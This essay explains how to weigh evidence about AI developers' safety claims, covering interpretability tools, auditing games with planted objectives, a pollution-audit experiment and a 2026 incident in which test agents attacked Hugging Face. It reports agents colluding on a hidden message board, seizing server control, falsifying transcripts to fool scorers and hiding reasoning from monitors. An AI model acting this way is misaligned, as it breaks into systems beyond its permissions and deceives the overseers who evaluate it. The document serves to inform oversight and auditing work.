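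David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's culture was broken. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

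Readers can't use a verdict on the company's culture to decide which of those 12 reports to trust less. But they can compare part of Robinson's argument with the incidents OpenAI has disclosed, without having to trust him. In a passage that appears in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argues that OpenAI works by trial and error, that this guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable.

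*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

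OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". In these answers, neither company denied that employees have these doubts.

#### Who speaks, and why

Two dozen sources can't show how common a view is. If the two companies together employed 10,000 people and only 1% held these doubts (both numbers are invented), a reporter could still look for sources among 100 people. The sources are better evidence that the debates happened, particularly if people who disagree about the remedy describe the same debate. An anonymous survey of everyone who works with the internal models would show how widespread the doubts are.

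People who resign are an even more selective sample, because the most worried have the most reason to leave. But current staff are selected too, since someone who thought the work indefensible would probably have left or never joined. An evaluator who listened only to them would hear too little worry. It helps when someone who stayed agrees with someone who left, as Hubinger did with Coxon.

Employees usually have a financial reason to be optimistic. Those who own shares lose money if a warning lowers the share price, even if they gave the warning anonymously. An evaluator should therefore discount a shareholder's praise of the company more than a shareholder's criticism. A critic who leaves to join or start a competitor has an interest in making the company look bad. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, which makes that motive unlikely, though public attention can also be a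 reward.

Some criticism also flatters the company. An investor who reads that a model is too powerful to release learns that the company has a very powerful model, and Mills's article appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The claim that the models are powerful therefore deserves a larger discount than the claim that staff can't control them. In this case, separate evidence supports the claim that the models are powerful, because an unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

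Grievance is harder to allow for. Bot Mutiny relays reports that OpenAI had earlier dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, with no reported connection to Robinson's departure. If one of those researchers now criticised OpenAI, the company could blame resentment, perhaps rightly, but a company can also dismiss people because they raise problems. Resentment mostly affects how someone judges and describes events, so an evaluator can heavily discount an angry former employee's opinion of management and still follow up any date, document or test name they provide.

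Non-disparagement agreements, in which departing staff promise not to criticise their employer, make silence less informative. Suppose 100 people leave each of two companies, and 10 are worried about safety at the careful company and 40 at the careless one. If half of those worried would speak publicly, the public hears from 5 critics of the careful company and 20 of the careless one. If nine in ten leavers at each company have signed these agreements, those numbers fall to about 0.5 and 2, and chance could easily hide the difference.

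A company that released its former staff from these agreements would give outsiders some evidence that it is careful, since a careless company would expect more damaging stories to come out. Whistleblower laws can also help, but they mostly protect reports about particular kinds of danger or lawbreaking, and much of what worries these employees may be legal.

#### The warning about internal use

Alan Chan and Sam Manning are outsiders who work at GovAI, a policy think tank, although OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder co-wrote their September paper on AI speeding up its own development. At a briefing on 29 September, Chan said that models inside the companies had often not gone through much safety testing and that safeguards were missing. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," he said (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He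 thought this was potentially a factor in recent incidents but didn't name any.

On its own, this warning would be second-hand testimony without an example. But both companies had already conceded the main point. OpenAI had said it deliberately left its safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had said its models were running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions when they hacked three companies. Because these admissions go against the companies' own interests, they are stronger evidence than the warning they support.

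They also limit what a published safety report can show. If a model's filters block 99% of dangerous requests in the public version, that result doesn't show what could happen when employees or other AI agents use the same model without the filters. Chan similarly said that published evaluations may not have represented how the companies used their models.

### Working notes and subpoenas

A model's chain of thought resembles an internal memo. On a hard problem, the model can use it to keep track of intermediate results, so it often contains part of the reasoning behind the answer. If training scores only the final answer, the model gets no direct reward for making its chain of thought look good. The chain of thought can therefore show things the answer leaves out, such as a plan to exploit the scoring rule or a suspicion that the task is a test.

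But the text is never a complete record of what the model computed. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Some of Mills's sources also said, though outsiders can't yet check this, that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for human monitors.

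Training a model against a monitor that reads its chain of thought can make that text less revealing without improving the model's conduct. Similarly, executives who expect a court to demand their emails can deliberately discuss a danger by telephone, so that the company's files reveal less than they know.

Suppose 60% of companies that know about a danger leave a written trace of it, while companies that don't know leave none. If a search of the files finds nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of ignorance is 1 divided by 0.4, or 2.5. An evaluator who was 60% confident that the company hadn't known becomes 79% confident. If executives have learned to avoid writing such things down, perhaps only 10% of the companies that know leave a trace. The ratio then falls to about 1.1, and the same search raises the evaluator's confidence to only about 63%.

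A damaging memo would still be strong evidence in both cases, as would a chain of thought in which a model plans to deceive someone.

Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that during the events that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them.

When an executive phones colleagues instead of emailing them, a lawyer can still question them under oath about the call. When a model reasons without writing its reasoning down, the remaining evidence is in its internal activity.

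### Translating internal activity into text

Between reading a prompt and writing a reply, a language model processes long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to activity in a brain. Nobody can read these numbers directly, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a way to turn them into ordinary sentences.

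The method uses two further language models. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt numbers match the original ones, and the researchers measure success as:

$$\text{share recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{average squared distance of activations from their mean}}$$

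If the descriptions were useless, the second model could do no better than guess the average activation, which would score zero. After initial training on summarising text, the pair scored about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This incentive differs from the one behind most self-reports, because the model that writes the descriptions isn't rewarded for making the activations sound harmless. A reassuring but uninformative description would make them harder to rebuild. But the score doesn't directly reward true descriptions either, so the two models could in principle develop a private code in which the ordinary meaning of the words is irrelevant. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers start both models from ordinary language models and penalise drift, but they still have to test whether the descriptions are right.

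In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and Claude normally ended the second with "rabbit". Descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it produced a rhyme that fitted the edit, though some of these lines were odd. So the description captured something that influenced what Claude wrote next.

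In a more practical case, Anthropic was checking Opus 4.6 before release and found that an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user's first language as Russian, despite the English prompts. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Anyone with the data could check those examples, so this explanation doesn't depend on trusting the tool.

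Suspicion of a test is harder to confirm, since nobody can look up what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned a test more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the descriptions indicated awareness of a test in 26% of cases on one set of programming problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. A model that only registered the style of a test question might give the same result, so this is better evidence that the model can distinguish tests from real use than that the distinction affects its behaviour.

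The descriptions also contain invented details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring words is more likely to be true. An evaluator who reads thousands of descriptions and quotes the most alarming one makes the same mistake as someone who picks a single memo out of 10,000.

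### Searching for a planted objective

An investigator's skill is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. In an auditing game, researchers therefore train a model to have a hidden objective and ask investigators who don't know the objective to find it. Marks and colleagues set up a game like this for teams of investigators in 2025.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents audit a model that Marks and colleagues had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. They could also find it without seeing the data that had produced the misalignment, which earlier work had needed.

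That difference matters outside the game. Training data can be the most direct evidence of a planted objective, because it may contain examples of the behaviour auditors are looking for. But if an objective emerges from a scoring rule that its designers thought was harmless, the data may not describe it at all. Outside auditors may also never get the data, since developers treat it as a trade secret. Auditors can also study a model's activations, but for a model like Claude this too requires the developer's cooperation.

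Success in an auditing game probably overstates how well auditors would do on an ordinary model. Researchers who plant an objective usually train it in thoroughly, while a tendency that develops by accident may be weak or appear only in unusual situations. Auditors in a game also know there is something to find. If every model in the game has a hidden objective, an auditor who always reports one never raises a false alarm. A better test would include some models with no planted objective and count how often auditors report one anyway.

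### How reliable these tools are now

In December 2026, Lindsey described a change of direction for the Anthropic team that studies its models' internals. The team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely, but now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason Lindsey gives is that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful. Another is that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

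Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An evaluator can largely accept this admission, because it comes from people who build the tools and would gain from praising them. Outsiders can also test the method, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for several open models.

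A monitor can help an investigator check a suspicious conversation even if it raises too many false alarms to screen every conversation. Suppose that a model secretly works against its user in 10 of a million conversations, and that a monitor flags 80% of these and 1% of the rest (all invented figures). It would catch eight of the 10 but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. An investigator who already suspects one conversation has a much easier job, because the monitor is 80 times as likely to flag it if the suspicion is right as if it is wrong.

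## Independent audits and incident investigations

When a developer searches its own records and reports finding nothing wrong, an evaluator may want an outsider to check. In most markets, though, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how much this arrangement distorts auditors' reports and what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

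### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm, which the factory hires and pays. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the chimney gases and wastewater, and send the results to the state regulator. Audit teams must renew their certificates every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

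Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking all the required samples would usually have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'.

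The colleges re-measured some factories under the old system too, without warning the auditors there. For soot and dust, these auditors had put 93% of factories within the legal limit, and 73% just under it. The colleges found only 41% within the limit and 19% just under it. Across all pollutants, the two systems compare as follows:

| | Factory hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
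| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 7 |

The last two rows follow from the first two if auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit. Under the old system, 29% of all readings were false passes, and the reform cut these by about 80%. A pass from a factory-hired auditor raised the chance that a reading was truly within the limit only from 56% to 66%. Under the reformed system, a pass raised it from 62% to 92%.

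Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could have run its filters properly for the day and polluted more afterwards. An honest auditor's reading would then look false when compared with an unannounced re-measurement. But factories under both systems knew when the auditor was coming, so advance notice can't explain why the reports differed so much between the two systems. It also wouldn't explain why so many readings fell just under the limit.

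Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reformed system. The reform therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower where the auditing had changed. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, which the regulator punishes most severely, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Accurate audits probably reduced pollution because a bad result could lead to a penalty.

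The researchers made the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Auditors under the reformed system reported noticeably more pollution once the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Random assignment may also matter, because factories that can choose their auditors have a reason to look for lenient ones, which gives auditors a reason to become known for leniency.

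An evaluator should therefore discount an audit heavily if the audited company hired the auditor, even if the auditor is a separate firm that could lose its certification. Credit ratings seem to have a similar problem. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared an agency that charges the companies it rates with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the agency that charges companies probably had more business at stake.

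### The attack on Hugging Face

In Gujarat, the colleges could check a reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet. Outsiders have no such routine check on what AI agents do inside a developer's computers, and have usually been able to look closely only after something went wrong. The fullest example so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. Three organisations, each with its own interests, published accounts of the attack.

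Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, which the company tracked through more than 17,000 logged events. The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had found no sign that they had tampered with the models it hosts, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

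Hugging Face could lose customers by admitting a break-in, so an evaluator can believe that admission almost completely. The company also advised others to keep a capable open-weight model ready for emergencies, because commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack. This may be good advice, but it also suits Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program using a particular flaw. OpenAI said the agents had become "hyperfocused" on the test and had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions. It also said its own security team had discovered the suspicious activity.

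This was true but incomplete. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, but didn't at first connect the two. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

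Other AI executives pressed OpenAI for details. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions at a meeting on 23 July. The company published its promised technical report on 26 August.

The technical report contains several admissions against interest. OpenAI acknowledged that in May, agents had begun leaving each other messages on a server meant for installing software. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They shut it down and made some repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The events that led to the attack began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused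 on these missed warnings, which OpenAI hadn't mentioned in its first announcement.

An evaluator can accept that the warnings happened without concluding that OpenAI is unusually candid. The first announcement left the warnings out, but that doesn't prove concealment. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the importance of the agents' messages in early July, so whoever drafted the announcement may not have known about them.

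On the day OpenAI published its report, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an investigation carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

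OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group learn to cheat, and because they tended to help their peers.

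### Where the accounts disagree

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July and 26 August | METR, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | Unknown AI agents | Its own agents, mostly running an unreleased research model | The same: about 95% ran the research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Why | Not known | To find the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Main evidence | Logs from its own systems | Its own logs, transcripts and training records | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied |

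OpenAI and METR gave different motives for the attack. METR concluded that the agents were looking mainly for information about the program that scored them, so they could fool it. METR's explanation seems more likely. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers for their tasks. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and stolen answers wouldn't have helped them pass that check. (METR understands that OpenAI hadn't switched it on.) But some agents downloaded private test material, so they may have had both motives.

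OpenAI's explanation makes the attack sound like ordinary cheating, which developers have dealt with for years. If METR is right, hundreds of agents cooperated to defeat the process used to evaluate them. That would be closer to the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, and it should make evaluators more cautious about the model's other scores.

The agents' records aren't fully reliable either, since the investigators found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR saw only small, obvious tests of falsification, but it couldn't rule out more careful attempts that it had missed. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR guessed that a grader would have read the same kind of transcript as the investigators did. If so, OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the investigators'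 finding. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't try to check its claims.

Evaluators usually treat a transcript as a record of what an agent did. If the agent can alter the transcript, it becomes partly a self-report, and evaluators should discount it. The agents' chains of thought may be more reliable in this case, because METR found that the agents showed no interest in changing them. Investigators can also compare a transcript with records held by someone else, such as Hugging Face's logs, since an agent would have to alter both to hide what it did.

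### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' first messages in May and their takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The two sides also agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The answer was yes, because impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. That is probably correct, but it also places some of the responsibility on the test.

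METR had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the attack or the training that had produced such agents. It also couldn't investigate whether the attack was part of a pattern, so evaluators can learn little from its investigation about how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. OpenAI described the attack as an "outlier scenario", while The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions 44 earlier incidents at major developers in which METR found agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

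In July, METR had argued that a full investigation would require outsiders to run the models involved, search the training data and interview staff. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, and their remit didn't cover the model's training. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the model.

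OpenAI also chose which transcripts to supply. The investigators began with about 285, pointed out gaps, and received nearly 1,200 more complete ones on their last visit, some of which they already had. To check how complete the collection was, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good example of checking a company's evidence without trusting the company, although the check couldn't reveal agents that never used the board.

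OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It withheld some details of how it trained and used the research model, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This statement is useful because METR could have left it out if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what counts as important.

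The researchers couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data. One analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR had no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

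The counts of agents and messages need only a small discount, because misreading one transcript would hardly change them. Claims about why agents acted need a larger discount, because they depend on a model's summaries of long and confusing chains of thought. A second analysis with another company's model would have helped, provided OpenAI was willing to let that model read the transcripts.

METR charged no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. A more serious conflict is that METR depends on developers for access. The investigators acknowledged that a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted and redacted it. They stood by their main conclusions. Gujarat's auditors had a similar conflict over fees rather than access, because a factory could refuse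 to hire them again.

This pressure favours the company, so readers can give nearly full weight to findings that embarrass OpenAI. METR's praise for OpenAI's openness deserves a larger discount, as does the absence of a criticism, particularly on a question outside the agreed scope.

### Whether to accept the company's terms

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such evaluators have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. Its author had recently run a long project to inform the public about AI risks inside companies. This requirement puts the burden of justification on the wrong side if the public has a strong interest in knowing. It also favours facts whose importance is already obvious, although outside scientists might find a use for details that neither the company nor the evaluator thought important.

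One reason to accept the terms was that METR couldn't compel OpenAI to hand over anything. If METR had refused them, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account. Some secrecy about the attack and the model's training is also reasonable. OpenAI also let the investigation run past the two days it had originally planned, inviting the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in their evidence.

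An investigator who omits two of ten damaging findings after each of five incidents to keep access may tell the public more than one who publishes all ten after the first incident and is never invited back. But readers can't know which findings are missing, or whether the investigator has started omitting five. Access that a company can't withdraw would remove the need for this compromise.

Outside access alone wouldn't make companies act on what investigators find. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers need backing from other measures, including a requirement to fix the faults they find. The Gujarat experiment supports her point, because the factories that faced the harshest penalties cleaned up the most.

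### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that discussions about auditing AI companies have overlooked an earlier problem, which is that the companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

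In Gujarat, a second person with the right instrument could check a claim such as "This chimney emits less than 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre." "The risk of losing control of this model is low" can't be checked that way, because people disagree about what to measure and how low is low enough. Even an honest, independent auditor who approved it would mostly be adding another opinion.

Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to focus on producing evidence, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as they can. She calls this "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to accept their judgement on difficult questions.

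She expects several benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to try it themselves, which is hard for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving quickly, could help set standards. People could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

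Requiring auditors to publish their evidence would partly replace the colleges' re-measurements in Gujarat, because an auditor would risk having an outsider find a mistake. The protection is weaker, though, because outsiders can usually check only the evidence the auditor chose to publish, while the colleges went back to the factory.

Cotra writes that a careful reader of the Hugging Face investigation can interpret it about as well as she can. That seems too generous, because readers don't have the transcripts or the instructions that the researchers gave their AI tools. They have the investigators' figures, a description of their methods and a small selection of quotations, so they can judge whether the conclusions follow from the published evidence but not whether the quotations are typical.

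Publishing more evidence also has drawbacks, since later models may learn from it and companies may respond by keeping fewer records. Cotra works at METR, so she has an interest in more investigations of this kind. But readers don't have to trust her to accept her argument, since anyone can look at a company's safety claims and ask what result would prove them wrong.

Even without a science of AI risk, OpenAI could publish how many alerts its monitors raised each month and how quickly staff responded, and an auditor could compare those figures with the raw records. The figures would have been informative in June 2026, when staff looked into an alert and let the run continue.

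### Who will choose and pay AI auditors

Illinois passed the first American state law that requires outside audits of large AI developers. From 1 January 2028, developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits are annual and apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

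Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But a developer that retains an auditor will choose the auditor itself and presumably pay the fee, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. AI auditors may be more careful than Gujarat's, because a false report about a famous company is more likely to attract journalists and lawyers than one about a small textile factory. But few developers earn $500 million a year, so losing one client could cost a specialised auditor much of its income. The law also sets requirements for auditors' access and for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). These requirements could limit leniency if developers have to publish enough for outsiders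 to see how the auditor reached its conclusion.

Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat reform without new methods for measuring AI risk. Developers could pay into a common fund, the state could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat a random sample of each auditor's checks. Repeating checks would work best for questions with definite answers, such as whether a developer reported an incident on time.

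Rubio-Licht reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require developers to give outside evaluators a place inside their development process. Dario Amodei has similarly proposed giving evaluators access like that of employees. An evaluator who is present all year could see evidence that never reaches an annual audit, but might find it harder to criticise people they work with every day.

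Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body. The planned body is modelled on a financial regulator that oversees American brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

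The authority would set the qualifications for independent auditors, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). In September, the planners hadn't decided which companies would belong to the authority or whether it would test models itself. They had discussed METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, but hadn't yet approached everyone they were considering. If Barnes took the post and METR applied to be an auditor, somebody else would have to decide on METR's application.

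The September plans also left open who would choose and pay each company's auditor. If developers could pick any approved auditor, the system would share the weakness of Gujarat's old one, in which the regulator certified every auditor but most of their passes were still unreliable. The authority could avoid this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from its members' fees. It would then need enough independence to assign a strict auditor to a company that funds it.
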